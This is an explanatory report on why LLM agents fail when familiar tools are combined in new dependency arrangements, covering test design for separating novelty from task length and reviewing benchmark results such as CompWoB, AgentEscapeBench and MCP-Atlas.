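# Why LLM agents fail on unfamiliar combinations of tools, and whether adaptive learning or continuous monitoring can close the gap

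## What is an unfamiliar combination of tools?

A large language model (LLM) is a program that generates text. On its own, it can draft an email but cannot send one. An LLM agent is an LLM running in a loop with a set of tools, which are functions for tasks such as searching a database, reading a calendar or sending a message. The model calls a tool, reads the result and picks the next step, until it has an answer. Companies use agents to write software, handle customer requests and move information between business systems.

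An agent can do well on the jobs its developers trained and tested it on, then fail on a job that needs the same tools in a different arrangement. For example, it may reliably look up invoices and read calendars, but fail when the right invoice depends on a calendar entry. Developers can train the model on more arrangements before deployment. After deployment, they can let the agent keep learning by changing its stored notes, its instructions or the model's weights (adaptive learning), or they can check its runs continually to catch failures and act on them (continuous monitoring). How much each approach helps depends on what is new about the job.

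### How a tool-using agent works

*What Are Tools Anyway?* (Wang, Cheng and colleagues, 2024) defines a tool as a function interface to a program that runs outside the language model. The model writes the function call and its inputs. Some tools fetch information, such as a weather service, some change something, such as a function that posts to a website, and others only compute, such as a calculator. An agent that sends a mistaken email can't take it back, while a mistaken lookup usually wastes only one step.

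The model receives each tool as text that gives its name, what it does and the arguments it takes. Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, released the Model Context Protocol (MCP) in November 2024 and donated it about a year later to an industry consortium under the Linux Foundation, according to SiliconANGLE's *Biggest ever MCP update brings metadata, cybersecurity enhancements* (2026). Anthropic's *Introducing the Model Context Protocol* says a common standard was needed because developers had to write a custom connection for every data source. In July 2026 the Model Context Protocol (2026) project reported close to half a billion monthly downloads of its main developer kits. Under the standard, an application sends one kind of message to list the available tools and another to call one of them, and the list may change over time. Adding a tool to an agent has therefore become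 easy, and users can readily combine tools that never appeared together in training.

Michael Bolin, an engineer at OpenAI, describes the loop itself in a post on the company's coding agent, Codex. As Bolin (2026), in *Unrolling the Codex agent loop*, sets it out, a run goes like this:

1. The software around the model assembles a prompt from its standing instructions, the tool descriptions and the user's request.
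2. The model generates either a final answer or a request for a tool call.
3. If the model has requested a call, the software carries it out, adds the output to the end of the prompt and queries the model again.
4. The cycle repeats until the model produces a message for the user instead of another call.

That surrounding software is called the harness. It executes every tool call, because the model only produces text. A single request can lead to hundreds of calls, so the harness must also keep the growing prompt within the model's length limit. Codex does this by replacing a long conversation with a shorter version. The full record of one run, from the request through every call and result to the final answer, is called a trajectory.

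At each step of the loop, the model works from the request and every earlier call and result. Any value that a later tool needs has to come from this history. Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026), a page of the current specification, gives the example of a shopping basket. One tool creates the basket and returns an identifier, which the model has to pass to a second tool to add items. The tools themselves contain no link between the two calls, so the model has to make it again in each run.

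The other feature is that the basic loop stops when the model produces a message instead of a tool call, without checking whether the message is true. This allows silent failures, in which a run ends normally with a confident report of success even though the job has gone wrong.

### How tools and combinations become familiar

A model can use a new tool by reading its description in the prompt, but training still makes a difference. Anthropic publishes fixed tool definitions for a few common operations, such as running shell commands and editing files. According to Anthropic's *How tool use works*, the company optimised Claude on thousands of successful trajectories that used these exact definitions, and Claude calls these tools more reliably than custom tools that do the same thing. Anthropic gives no figures for the difference. Going by this example, a single tool can be called familiar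 if the model has been trained to use it under the same name and with the same arguments.

Developers give a model this practice in two main ways. In supervised fine-tuning (SFT), the model learns to imitate recorded trajectories. In reinforcement learning (RL), it attempts tasks and receives a reward that depends on the outcome. A common form of RL, group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), has the model attempt the same task several times and scores each attempt by how far its reward is above or below the group's average.

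SFT and GRPO seem to have different strengths. *SFT or RL for Tool-Calling Agents?* (2026) compares them on Qwen3 models with between 0.6 and 32 billion parameters. A light version of SFT, which trains a small set of added weights, gave the best results on tasks like those in the training data. GRPO had a modest advantage on other datasets. The comparison covers only one model family, and GRPO used far more computing per training example, so the results don't show which method works better for the same amount of computing.

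Whichever method developers choose, the training tasks contain particular tools in particular arrangements. The model practises the arrangements along with the tools.

### One errand, two dependency graphs

Take an invented agent at a small consultancy. It has a calendar, an expense database and email, and it reaches them through four tools:

- `list_events` returns the upcoming meetings, each with its time, client and contact address.
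- `move_event` shifts a meeting to the next free two-hour slot and returns only a confirmation.
- `find_invoice` takes a client's name and returns the amount and the file of that client's latest invoice.
- `send_email` sends a message, with or without an attachment.

The agent's training included many runs of one task, finding an invoice and emailing it. For example, "Send Harlow's latest invoice to accounts" takes two calls. A dependency graph shows which calls need the output of which others. The graph for this task has two points, with an arrow from `find_invoice` to `send_email` because the email needs the file. In other training runs, the agent used two calendar tools, one to read out the week's meetings and one to move a meeting, so it has practised with all four tools.

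Now a new request arrives: "Email the client I'm seeing next their latest invoice, and tell them when we meet. If it comes to more than €10,000, move us to a two-hour slot first." Suppose the next meeting is with Harlow on Thursday at ten, and the invoice is for €14,000. A correct run has five calls:

1. `list_events` gives Harlow, Thursday, ten o'clock.
2. `find_invoice`, with Harlow's name, gives €14,000 and the file.
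3. `move_event` confirms that the meeting has moved.
4. `list_events`, a second time, gives Friday at two, and Harlow's address.
5. `send_email` sends the file and the new time to that address.

This graph has five points and six arrows. The first calendar reading leads to the invoice lookup, because it provides the client's name, and to the move, because it identifies the meeting to move. The lookup leads to the move, because the amount determines whether to move the meeting, and to the email, because it provides the file. The move leads to the second calendar reading, because the time from the first is now out of date. The second reading leads to the email.

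An agent that habitually starts with `find_invoice` might do so again, even though it has no client name to search for. Or it might do everything correctly up to the move and then write the email with "Thursday at ten", the old time, which is still in its history. Every call then succeeds and the final message looks fine, but the client turns up on the wrong day. *CompoWorld* (Yang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that deliberately builds this trap into the training tasks it generates. An intermediate step makes an earlier value stale, and the agent has to read it again.

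The new request also needs five calls, where the old one needed two, and it includes a condition. So if the agent fails, the failure alone does not prove that the unfamiliar arrangement caused it.

A combination of tools is new to an agent when each tool is familiar but their set, order or dependency graph did not occur in the agent's training or earlier experience. The invented request is new in all three respects, because no training run used the calendar and the expense database together, read the calendar after changing it, or had a dependency graph of this shape.

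The graph can be new even when the set of tools and their order are familiar. An agent could handle both "Email Harlow their latest invoice and say when we meet" and "Email the client I'm seeing next their latest invoice" by calling `list_events`, `find_invoice` and `send_email`, in that order. For the first request, the calendar and invoice lookups are independent, and both feed the email. For the second, the invoice lookup can't start until the calendar provides the client's name. A log that recorded only tool names would be identical for the two runs. Wang and colleagues make a related distinction between parallel calls, which can go out together, and nested calls, where one call's output becomes another's input. They also include calls that repeat until some condition holds, such as trying to buy a ticket until the purchase goes through.

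### Four kinds of novelty

A request can be unfamiliar in other ways too, and the differences matter because the remedies differ. The consultancy's agent could run into any of these:

| What is new | Example | What stays the same |
|---|---|---|
| The wording | "Shoot accounts the latest Harlow bill" | The tools and the two-call errand |
| The tools | The firm buys a new expense database, whose lookup tool has another name and other arguments | The errand: look up, then email |
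| The combination | The request that depends on the calendar | Every tool, with its name, description and arguments |
| The environment | The same model goes to work on a hospital's bed bookings | Perhaps the shape of some errands |

This report is about new combinations of familiar tools. An agent that struggles with a new tool may only need a better description of it. Better descriptions of individual tools are less likely to help with a new combination, because the agent already has a good description of each tool and has used each one successfully.

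Studies often mix different kinds of novelty. *Can Agents Generalize to the Open World?* (Lv, Wu and colleagues, 2026) separates changes in the user's queries, the tool set, the tools' feedback and the domain, but its tool-set category includes both a renamed tool and a reversed dependency between two tools. In the table above, a renamed tool counts as a new tool, while a reversed dependency counts as a new combination. Similarly, GRPO's advantage on other datasets in *SFT or RL for Tool-Calling Agents?* is useful to anyone deploying the agent, but it does not show which kind of novelty the training helped with, because datasets can differ in wording, tools and combinations all at once.

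A real change can introduce new tools and a new combination at the same time. This happens if the new expense database needs two calls where the old one needed one.

### Why most combinations must be new

No training set can cover more than a sliver of the possible combinations, and a short calculation shows why. The number of different sets of K services that one can pick from a library of n is

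n! / (K! (n − K)!)

where n! means n × (n − 1) × … × 1. Twenty services give 15,504 sets of five. The library in *CompoWorld* has 448 services, which give about 1.47 × 10^11 sets of five, or 147 billion. For a fixed K the count grows roughly as n^K / K!, so a library twice as large has about 32 times as many sets of five. Adding one more service to the 448 would create some 1.66 billion new ones.

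These figures count only sets. An agent can visit five services in 120 orders, even if it visits each just once. A single order can also have more than one dependency graph, as the two Harlow emails show.

But most of these sets don't form a sensible task. The *CompoWorld* library includes a log of athletic training and a service that compares AI models, and few tasks need both. Yang, Xu and colleagues call their figures counts of "candidate compositions", and later steps, which write and check the tasks, determine which ones support meaningful work. The 147 billion is best read as an upper limit on the number of sets of five that could be useful.

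A sensible combination of tools can still look odd. In one *CompoWorld* task, the agent prepares a community meetup using a calendar, a shared mailbox, a Reddit thread and a weather service. If snow is forecast, the agent has to move the event online, announce the change in the thread and invite the confirmed volunteers to an online meeting. A developer listing useful sets of services might well miss this combination.

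Even if only one in a million sets of five tools makes sense, about 147,000 sets remain, each with its own possible orders and graphs. *CompoWorld* trains its model on 3,000 recorded trajectories and 1,000 RL tasks, and training on that scale has to leave out most of the sensible combinations too. Requests are not spread evenly over the possibilities, so these counts don't show how often a deployed agent will meet a combination left out of its training. If the consultancy's staff mostly ask their agent to "find the invoice, then email it", it may go for weeks without meeting a new combination, while an agent that serves thousands of firms may meet one every few minutes.

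## How can a test show that novelty causes the failure?

The consultancy's new request was both unfamiliar and longer than the task its agent had practised. To separate the effects of novelty and length, a tester needs two groups of tasks that are equally long and equally hard, one with tool combinations the agent has practised and one with combinations it hasn't.

### Two measures

Write S_known(L) for the agent's success rate on tasks of L steps whose combinations occurred in its training, and S_new(L) for its success rate on tasks of the same length whose combinations did not. The generalisation gap is the difference:

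G(L) = S_known(L) − S_new(L)

The excess drop needs no known tasks of that length. It starts from the success rates of the individual steps, p_1 to p_L, and subtracts the observed success rate S on the whole task:

E = (p_1 × p_2 × … × p_L) − S

Suppose an agent gets each step right 95% of the time, so its expected success rate on an eight-step task is about 66% (0.95^8). It completes 64% of known eight-step tasks and 40% of new ones. Because 64% is close to the expected rate, length explains nearly all of the drop from 95% to 64%. Novelty explains the further 24-point drop on new tasks, provided the two groups differ in nothing else. A tester who compared only the new tasks with the single steps would see a 55-point drop and might attribute it all to novelty, although more than half is due to length.

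The excess drop is 2 points for the known tasks and 26 for the new ones. If both groups have the same steps, the 24-point difference is exactly the generalisation gap, because the product cancels out. The 26 points also include any drop from joining eight steps in a familiar way, which is small here only because of the numbers chosen for this example.

### When steps are not independent

Multiplying the rates assumes that the steps are independent, so each is as reliable after the earlier steps have succeeded as it is alone. In real agents, a step is sometimes more reliable after earlier successes and sometimes less.

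Suppose an agent misreads 5% of requests, gets every step of those wrong, and makes no errors on the rest. It then succeeds on 95% of individual steps and also on 95% of eight-step tasks, although multiplying the step rates would predict only 66% for the tasks (0.95⁸). If this agent scored 66% on new tasks, the calculated excess drop would be zero, even though the new combinations had lowered its success rate by 29 points.

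Lv and colleagues point out that a mistake at one step can change what the tool returns, and that this result stays in the history and affects every later decision. This matters most when a tester measures each step's success rate from complete runs, because the same mistake can be counted at several steps. For example, if one mistake ruins everything after it, complete runs could show a success rate of 95% at the first step, 90% at the second and 66% at the eighth. Multiplying all eight rates predicts that 16% of runs will succeed, but 66% actually do, which gives a meaningless excess drop of minus 50 points. The tester can avoid this by giving the model a correct history up to each step and scoring only the next call.

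If each of eight steps fails in 5% of runs, at most 40% of runs can contain an error, however the errors are correlated, so at least 60% must succeed. If only 40% of runs on the new tasks succeed, at least one step must be failing more often than it did in isolation.

The generalisation gap doesn't rely on the independence assumption, because it compares two observed rates. But the two groups of tasks must match, which is hard to arrange.

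### What else could lower the score

The number of tools a task needs is the obvious confound. *TRAJECT-Bench* (He, Dai and colleagues, 2025) tested models on tasks that needed from three to more than ten tools. Every model it plotted did worse as the number of tools grew, with the steepest fall between three and five. If the unfamiliar tasks need slightly more tools than the familiar ones, an average over all tasks can therefore show a gap that novelty didn't cause. Testers should compare familiar and unfamiliar tasks that need the same number of tools.

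A chain of dependent calls may be harder than the same number of independent calls. Gemini 2.5 Pro chose exactly the right tools in 85.1% of the benchmark's plainly worded parallel tasks and 80.7% of its sequential ones. The two groups should therefore also match in how many calls depend on earlier results.

The wording of a request can matter more than either. *TRAJECT-Bench* pairs the same parallel tool calls with two versions of the request, one direct and one that only hints at what the user wants. Claude 4 chose exactly the right tools for 84.6% of the direct requests and 44.5% of the indirect ones. The tools were the same, but accuracy fell by 40 points, compared with 24 in the invented case. Testers can control for such differences by writing both groups of requests in the same style and checking that their individual steps are equally hard.

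New tasks may also make the prompt longer because they have longer tool results or tool lists. To control for this, a tester can give both groups of tasks the same tool list and pad the shorter histories with irrelevant material.

If the new combinations rely more heavily on badly described tools, the score will fall for reasons unrelated to the combination. Using every tool about equally often in both groups prevents this. He et al. took their tools from a public marketplace, where one description read, in full, "Get price (symbol)", although the tool also limited results to 50 items per page. They ran each tool, discarded those that returned errors and rewrote unclear descriptions.

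The fault may also lie in the verifier, which checks whether the agent completed the task. *ToLeaP* (2025) analyses more than 3,000 failures by 41 models and attributes at least 10% of them to inaccurate information in the benchmarks. One benchmark had a typing error in its prompt template. Another cut off answers at 256 tokens (short pieces of text), which penalised long answers.

A verifier that accepts only one route to the answer can exaggerate the gap, because the test's designers may have overlooked valid routes through an unfamiliar combination. Errors that are equally common on good and bad runs hide part of the gap instead. The automatic verifier in *ToolLLM* (Qin, Liang and colleagues, 2023) agreed with human judges on 87.1% of pass-or-fail decisions. If a verifier is wrong 12.9% of the time on both good and bad runs, it multiplies every gap by 1 − 2 × 0.129, or 0.742, so a true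 gap of 24 points looks like about 18. It is safer to check the outcome, such as whether Harlow received the right file and the right time, and to have people regrade a sample from both groups.

Scores from different harnesses aren't comparable. Qin and colleagues' model, ToolLLaMA, passed 29.0% of the tests with ReACT, in which the model alternates between reasoning and tool calls along a single path, and 66.7% with a search procedure that let it abandon a path and try another. A test of novelty therefore needs the same harness, instructions and limit on attempts for both familiar and unfamiliar tool combinations.

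Then there is chance. With n tasks in each group, the standard error of the gap is

√[ S_known(1 − S_known)/n + S_new(1 − S_new)/n ]

For success rates of 64% and 40% with 100 tasks per group, the standard error of the difference is 6.9 points, so a 95% confidence interval for the gap runs from roughly 11 to 37 points. With 25 tasks per group, the interval includes zero. Tasks built from the same combination tend to succeed or fail together, so a hundred variations on three combinations provide much less information than a hundred separate combinations. Repeating each task several times shows how much one model's results vary, but the tester has to train the model more than once to find out whether another training run would produce the same gap.

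### Where the test design came from

The basic design keeps every part in the training data and holds out some of the ways to combine them. It comes from research on compositional generalisation, the ability to handle new arrangements of familiar parts, and predates tool-using LLM agents.

*Generalization without systematicity* (Lake and Baroni, 2017) introduced SCAN, a benchmark of 20,910 commands, such as "jump twice", that a neural network must translate into sequences of actions. Lake and Baroni tested recurrent networks, an older design that reads text one word at a time. When they chose the test commands at random, the best network averaged 99.8% correct over five training runs. The test commands were new, but their parts had often appeared in similar combinations during training.

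Lake and Baroni then trained the networks on commands that needed up to 22 actions and tested them on commands that needed 24 to 48. The best score was 20.8%. But this test changed both the length and the combination, and the follow-up paper *Rearranging the Familiar* (2018) points out that long sequences are notoriously hard anyway. When Lake and Baroni told the best network how long each answer should be, its score rose to 60.2%. Much of the apparent failure to combine familiar parts was therefore due to length.

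In a third test, the networks were trained on "jump" only as a command by itself, but on verbs such as "run" in every kind of combination. *Compositionality decomposed* (2019) reports that they then did very poorly on commands such as "jump twice". The corresponding mistake in a tool test would be to call a tool familiar when the agent has only used it alone. *Jump to better conclusions* (2018) argues that SCAN does not necessarily test for strong generalisation, and *Rearranging the Familiar* uses new splits to test whether a network that has learned "jump", "around" and "right" can interpret "jump around right".

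Keysers, Schärli and colleagues (2019), in *Measuring Compositional Generalization*, put numbers on the design. They call the basic parts atoms and the ways of combining them compounds. A model might train on "Who directed Inception?" and "Did Christopher Nolan produce Goldfinger?", then face "Who produced Inception?" in the test. To measure how far the training and test sets differ, they use

D = 1 − Σ p_k^α q_k^(1−α)

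where p_k and q_k are the shares of item k in the training and test sets. D is 0 if the two distributions are identical and 1 if they have nothing in common. For atoms, α is 0.5. For compounds it is 0.1, which makes the result depend mostly on whether a compound occurs in training at all and less on how often. Keysers and colleagues kept the atom divergence at or below 0.02 and made the compound divergence as large as they could, about 0.7 in their dataset of 239,357 questions, CFQ. All three types of network they tested failed to generalise, and accuracy fell as compound divergence rose.

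*Compositional Generalization in Semantic Parsing* (2020) calls such splits fair because the individual rules are about equally common in training and test. The splits still didn't fully match for length, since training outputs were 0.73 to 0.84 times as long as test outputs.

### Holding out combinations of tools

For an agent, the atoms are tools and the compounds are pieces of dependency graphs. A test of the consultancy's agent could work like this:

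1. Draw the dependency graph of every task available for training.
2. Hold out every task in which `find_invoice` gets the client's name from `list_events`. Keep enough other tasks that both tools remain common in training, including in multi-step work.
3. Train the agent on the remaining tasks.
4. Test it on fresh requests from both groups, matched as described above. Reusing the training requests would inflate S_known, because the agent might simply remember the answers.
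5. Train a second copy of the original model with the two groups swapped.

The last step takes a lot of compute, but it controls for several confounds at once. Each task is familiar to one copy and new to the other, so its length, wording, tool descriptions and verifier are the same for both. The two copies need equal amounts of training, and each task's score should be an average over several training runs.

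Most tool benchmarks hold out something other than combinations of familiar tools. *ToolLLM* tests three levels of novelty: new instructions for familiar tools, new tools from a familiar category, and new tools from an unfamiliar category. Its training data covers 16,464 functions, and Qin and colleagues sampled it to include "most of their combinations", so the benchmark has no systematic set of new combinations. With the search procedure, ToolLLaMA passed 57% of single-tool requests at the first level, 61% at the second, and 62% at the third. New tools didn't lower its score, although the groups may not have been equally hard. It passed 77% of requests that drew on several tools from one category.

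*ToLeaP* reports that a later version of ToolLLaMA made errors more than 25% of the time on new tools from the same source. To learn how much of this is due to novelty, one would need the error rate on familiar tools of equal difficulty.

Recent work still concentrates on new tools. *Toolcompass* (2026) uses separate sets of tools for training and testing, though some have similar functions. *Teaching LLMs to Learn Tool Trialing and Execution through Environment Interaction* (2026) sorts tools into three groups by how similar their documentation is, and counts a request as familiar if all the tools it needs are in the high-similarity group. Such a request could still need a combination the agent has never seen. *Beyond Individual Intelligence* (2026), a survey, labels methods by whether their evaluations used familiar conditions, new tasks, new tools or new environments, but has no separate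 label for new combinations.

He, Neville and colleagues (2025), in *GenTool*, come closer to the idea with a grid of four scenarios, which they use to evaluate a training method:

| | Tool seen in training | Tool not seen in training |
|---|---|---|
| Request seen in training | Both are familiar, but the agent has not used this tool for this request | A familiar request now has a new tool that can answer it |
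| Request not seen in training | A new request needs a familiar tool | Both are new |

The top-left scenario is a small test of a held-out combination. Training pairs one request with a weaker tool and a different request with the better tool. In the test, the model has to choose the better tool for the first request. But each request needs only one tool, so the grid has no dependency graphs and can't test whether an agent can feed one tool's output into another.

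AppWorld has the dependencies that GenTool lacks. *ACCORD* (2026) describes it as a test of multi-step work across connected applications, and groups it with benchmarks in which agents don't know the tools or the structure of the data in advance. That makes it a useful test of how an agent copes with an unfamiliar environment. But a low score could come from the new tools, the new data or the new combination. To measure the generalisation gap, AppWorld would need an additional split in which every application appears in training and only some combinations are held out.

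### When the training data is secret

All of these designs require the tester to know which tasks the model was trained on. Companies generally keep the training data of their leading models secret, so an outsider can't sort tasks into known and new. A combination that looks bizarre may have appeared in training thousands of times. *GenTool* leaves models without its extra training out of the four-way comparison because it considers every input unseen for them, but their original training could easily have included similar tools and requests.

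Mislabelling familiar combinations as new makes the gap look smaller. If a quarter of the supposedly new combinations were familiar, the invented agent would score 46% on them instead of 40%, and its gap would shrink from 24 points to 18. A small gap is therefore weak evidence that a model handles new combinations well when its training data is secret. A large gap between well-matched groups is more informative, although the tester still has to guess which combinations are new.

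Calculating the excess drop requires no such guess, since the tester can measure performance on the steps and the whole task directly. The drop shows that joining the steps lowers performance, but not how much of the loss comes from novelty.

Another approach is to create something the model is unlikely to have seen. Lv and colleagues do this in an artificial environment, where they train Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on 6,050 examples and test it on 880 others with changes absent from the training examples. They know exactly what the model saw in this last stage of training, but not in its original training. Three of their changes could also be used to test models whose training is entirely secret.

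The simplest test replaces a tool's name with a random one, such as `Tool_2A3D`. If performance falls, the model was relying on the name and not just the description. This makes the tool look new, but the task may still follow a very common pattern, such as looking something up and then sending it. Tests with invented tools have the same limitation unless the tester also invents new ways for the tools to depend on each other.

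Lv and colleagues also change a tool's rule but keep its name and arguments. A tool that multiplied a value by 0.5 in training multiplies it by 0.1 in the test, and its description gives the new factor. A wrong answer based on 0.5 is good evidence that the model used the rule it learned in training. But it is little evidence that unfamiliar combinations cause failures, because the same error can occur in a single call.

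Reversing a dependency between tools comes closest to testing whether novelty causes the failure. If tool A used to provide an input for tool B, the new documentation makes A require B's output. Models trained by SFT and by RL both did much worse after this change. But besides presenting a new combination, a reversal contradicts a practised order and changes what the tools require. An agent might fail because of an old habit, yet handle a new combination well if it doesn't conflict with anything the agent has learned.

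A tester could avoid some of these problems by controlling what the agent practises after training. The tester would invent a set of tools, let the agent practise some combinations of them, and then compare its performance on those with its performance on matched combinations it hadn't practised. Different agents could practise different halves of the combinations, as in the swapped training runs above. This would measure the effect of novelty relative to a known period of practice, even if the model's training data were secret, but the result might not apply to combinations that were present in or missing from that data.

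## How large is the gap, and do the strongest models still show it?

Small and older models do much worse on web tasks assembled from familiar parts than their errors on the individual parts would predict. The strongest current models have plenty of scores on multi-tool work, but the large benchmarks don't compare known and new tool combinations of equal length, so readers have to infer the size of the gap.

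### Web tasks assembled from familiar parts

MiniWoB is a collection of small web exercises, such as ticking checkboxes, entering a password or closing a dialog box. *Exposing Limitations of Language Model Agents in Sequential-Task Compositions on the Web* (Furuta, Matsuo and colleagues, 2023) joined two to eight of these exercises into longer tasks, linking their instructions with phrases such as "and then". The resulting benchmark, CompWoB, has 50 tasks. Agents built on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 succeeded on 94.0% of the simple exercises but 24.9% of the joined ones.

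Task length explains only part of this drop. If errors were independent, an agent that gets 94% of exercises right would complete 88% of tasks that join two exercises and 61% of tasks that join eight. The excess drop (the product of the success rates on the parts, minus the observed rate) is therefore at least 36 points. This estimate is rough because 94% is an average and CompWoB may use the harder exercises more often.

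Furuta and colleagues also tested smaller models that had been fine-tuned on the simple exercises alone. This is a cleaner test of novelty, because the fine-tuning data is known to contain none of the combinations. The success rate fell from 85.4% on the simple exercises to 54.8% on the combinations. If the tasks joined four exercises on average, independent errors would cause about the same fall (0.854⁴ is 53%), so these models may have had no excess drop. A better model from the same study, HTML-T5++, fell from 95.2% to 61.5%. Even if every task joined eight exercises, independent errors would only reduce its success rate to 67%, so its excess drop is at least six points.

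The order of the instructions also affected performance. A second version of each task required the same actions in the same order (A, B, C), but told the agent to "do B and C, after doing A". The fine-tuned agents' performance dropped by 23.8%, and the prompted agents' by 6.9%.

CompWoB has few tasks with more than five components. *Learning Simple Test-Time Environments for LLM Web Agents* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) extends it with an automatic generator. The extended version, CompWoB+, has 600 tasks, 100 for each size from three to eight components. All the components of a task appear on one page. The predictions below assume that each component fails at a constant rate and independently of the others.

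| Model | Three components | Eight components | Predicted at eight | Excess drop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 85% | 19% | 65% | 46 points |
| GPT-4o-mini | 97% | 46% | 92% | 46 points |

The prediction for Qwen3-8B is 0.85^(8/3), because eight components are 8/3 times as many as three. With 100 tasks per size, chance could move the excess drop by about 16 points either way for Qwen3-8B and 13 for GPT-4o-mini. The true uncertainty is probably larger, because CompWoB draws on ten basic modules, which give only 45 different sets of eight if no module repeats, so many of the 100 largest tasks would share a set. The calculation also starts from three-component tasks rather than single components, so if joining three components already lowers success, the full excess drop is more than 46 points.

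For GPT-4o-mini, the result holds even if the errors are correlated. It completed 97% of three-component tasks, so the average component failed at most 3% of the time. Eight components with that failure rate would make at most 24% of tasks fail, so at least 76% should succeed. GPT-4o-mini completed 46%. Unless the larger tasks happened to use harder modules, the components became less reliable when there were more of them. The same argument doesn't give a useful limit for Qwen3-8B, because eight failure rates of up to 15% can add up to more than 100%.

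Li and colleagues conclude that the drop is primarily a failure of compositional generalisation, not a lack of basic knowledge. Both models handle three components well, which is convincing evidence that they have the basic knowledge, but it is less certain that compositional generalisation is the main problem. A page with eight components has more buttons, fields and text to search, and an agent might do just as badly on a crowded page it had practised many times. CompWoB+ has no matched set of practised combinations to rule this out. When Li and colleagues had the agents split the page into parts and try those first, success at eight components rose to 61% and 88%, which suggests that crowding accounts for much of the drop.

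A tester could separate the two effects by adding five irrelevant components to a three-component task. If success still fell to 19%, crowding would explain the whole drop.

### Longer dependency graphs in an escape room

Both models in that comparison are small, and GPT-4o-mini dates from 2024. *AgentEscapeBench* (Guo, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested sixteen models, including some of the strongest from early 2026, on 270 escape-room puzzles. The agent has to escape using tools that decode text, open archives, decrypt files or find the shortest path through a network. The tools run real code, and a program checks the final answer against a single correct value.

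A generator builds each puzzle backwards. It picks a final tool, finds other tools whose outputs could serve as its inputs, then does the same for those tools until the dependency graph has 5, 10, 15, 20 or 25 nodes. It discards any graph that repeats an earlier one. A language model then writes clues that partly reveal which output goes where, and some tools stay hidden until the agent has solved an earlier step. People attempted the same puzzles through the same interface, one person per puzzle.

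| Success rate (%) | 5 | 10 | 15 | 20 | 25 | Predicted at 25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 98.3 | 95.0 | 85.0 | 81.7 | 80.0 | 92 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 90.0 | 83.3 | 80.0 | 71.0 | 60.0 | 59 |
| GPT-5.4 | 96.7 | 83.3 | 70.0 | 53.3 | 43.3 | 84 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 91.7 | 83.3 | 83.3 | 60.0 | 13.3 | 65 |

The last column is the success rate on five-point graphs raised to the fifth power, which is the rate we would expect if errors were independent and the error rate stayed constant. Claude Opus 4.6, the best model, did almost exactly as well as predicted. Its success rate fell by 30 points, compared with 18 for people, which Guo and colleagues interpret as a failure to generalise. But a model that makes more errors on short puzzles will fall further on long ones even if novelty has no effect. The drop beyond what was predicted is about zero for Claude Opus 4.6 and 12 points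 for people.

Claude Opus 4.6 may still have a gap. The test included only 60 puzzles with five points and 30 with 25, so the model's excess drop could be about 30 percentage points higher or lower. The excess drops for GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview are 41 and 51 percentage points, too large for chance to explain. Models with similar scores on short puzzles can therefore differ widely on long ones. The weaker models did even worse. None of the eight others that attempted 20-point graphs solved more than 37% of them, and Qwen3-8B solved no puzzles with ten or more points.

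Length is again a confound, because a five-point puzzle needs about nine tool calls, counting those that only inspect an object, and a 20-point puzzle needs about 37. The agents' mistakes made the runs longer. GPT-5.4 averaged 214 calls on the 20-point puzzles and Claude Opus 4.6 101, so GPT-5.4 had a much longer history to work from.

Guo and colleagues also used the benchmark to measure dependency errors more directly, counting how often an agent called a tool before it had the results the tool needed. On five-point graphs, most models did this in fewer than 9% of the calls that depended on earlier results. On 20-point graphs, the rate was 17.1% for Claude Opus 4.6 and 45.1% for Doubao-Seed-2.0-Pro. Because the agent gets an error message and can try again, an early call often wastes only a step. That may explain why Claude Opus 4.6 made more of these mistakes on larger graphs but still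 finished about as many puzzles as its results on small graphs would predict.

The tools' interfaces, the setting and the dependency graphs are all unfamiliar in these puzzles, and there is no familiar version to compare them with. Guo and colleagues point out that people face the same unfamiliar room and do better than the agents. But people may be better at keeping track of any long task, familiar or not. Testing agents on the same graphs after they had practised half of them would show whether unfamiliarity explains the agents' worse performance.

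WildToolBench produced the lowest scores. Yu, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested 57 models on it in *Benchmarking LLM Tool-Use in the Wild*, and none got more than 15% right. They based it on three habits of real users, who ask for things that need several tool calls in a particular arrangement, leave part of what they want unsaid or spread it over several messages, and switch between requests, clarifications and small talk. Only the first habit involves combinations of tools.

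*Benchmarking LLM Tool-Use in the Wild* also reports controlled experiments, from which Yu and colleagues conclude that the real challenge is user behaviour, not artificially complex tasks. They argue that a model must understand users as well as execute tools. This fits *TRAJECT-Bench*, where indirect wording alone sharply lowered accuracy. The 15% ceiling is good evidence that agents struggle with the way people talk, but it would be a mistake to read the other 85% as a generalisation gap.

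### Scores on short tasks with many tools

The strongest models do far better when the request is clear and the task is short. Scale AI, a company that supplies training data and evaluates models, maintains MCP-Atlas, a benchmark of 1,000 human-written tasks that use 220 tools on 36 real servers. Most tasks need more than one server, and a typical task takes three to six tool calls. In about a third of the tasks, a later action depends on what an earlier tool returned.

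The agent sees 10 to 25 tools, including 5 to 10 plausible ones it doesn't need. These distractors usually come from the same servers as the right tools, so the agent can't choose by server name alone. According to the benchmark's paper, *MCP-Atlas* (2026), earlier work had identified difficulty finding the right tool as a primary cause of failure.

Meta's Muse Spark has the best score in Scale AI's table, 82.2%, followed by Claude Opus 4.7 with 79.1%, Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview with 78.2%, Claude Opus 4.6 with 76.8%, GLM-5.1 with 75.6% and GPT-5.5 with 75.3%. Scale AI's headline figure for the top pass rate is 83.6%. Among older models, GPT-5.1 scores 50.1% and o3-pro scores 44.5%. A judge model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, scores the model's answer 0, 0.5 or 1 on each claim in the reference answer, and the task passes if the average is at least 0.75.

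Part of the apparent progress comes from a change in the test. In April 2026, Scale AI upgraded the judge, let agents retry after temporary tool errors, and replaced the limit of 20 turns with one of 100 tool calls. Claude Opus 4.5's score rose from 62.3%, the highest before the change, to 69.8%. A fair comparison uses only models tested under the new rules, and among those Muse Spark still scores almost 38 points higher than o3-pro.

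These scores measure how well models use several tools together, but not specifically how well they handle new combinations. One MCP-Atlas task asks for the IPO share prices of Microsoft, Apple, Amazon and Google, then asks which was lowest and by what percentage it was below the highest. This takes four lookups and a little arithmetic, a pattern that probably came up many times in any frontier model's training. Other MCP-Atlas tasks may well need a combination that is new to a given model, but nobody has labelled which ones.

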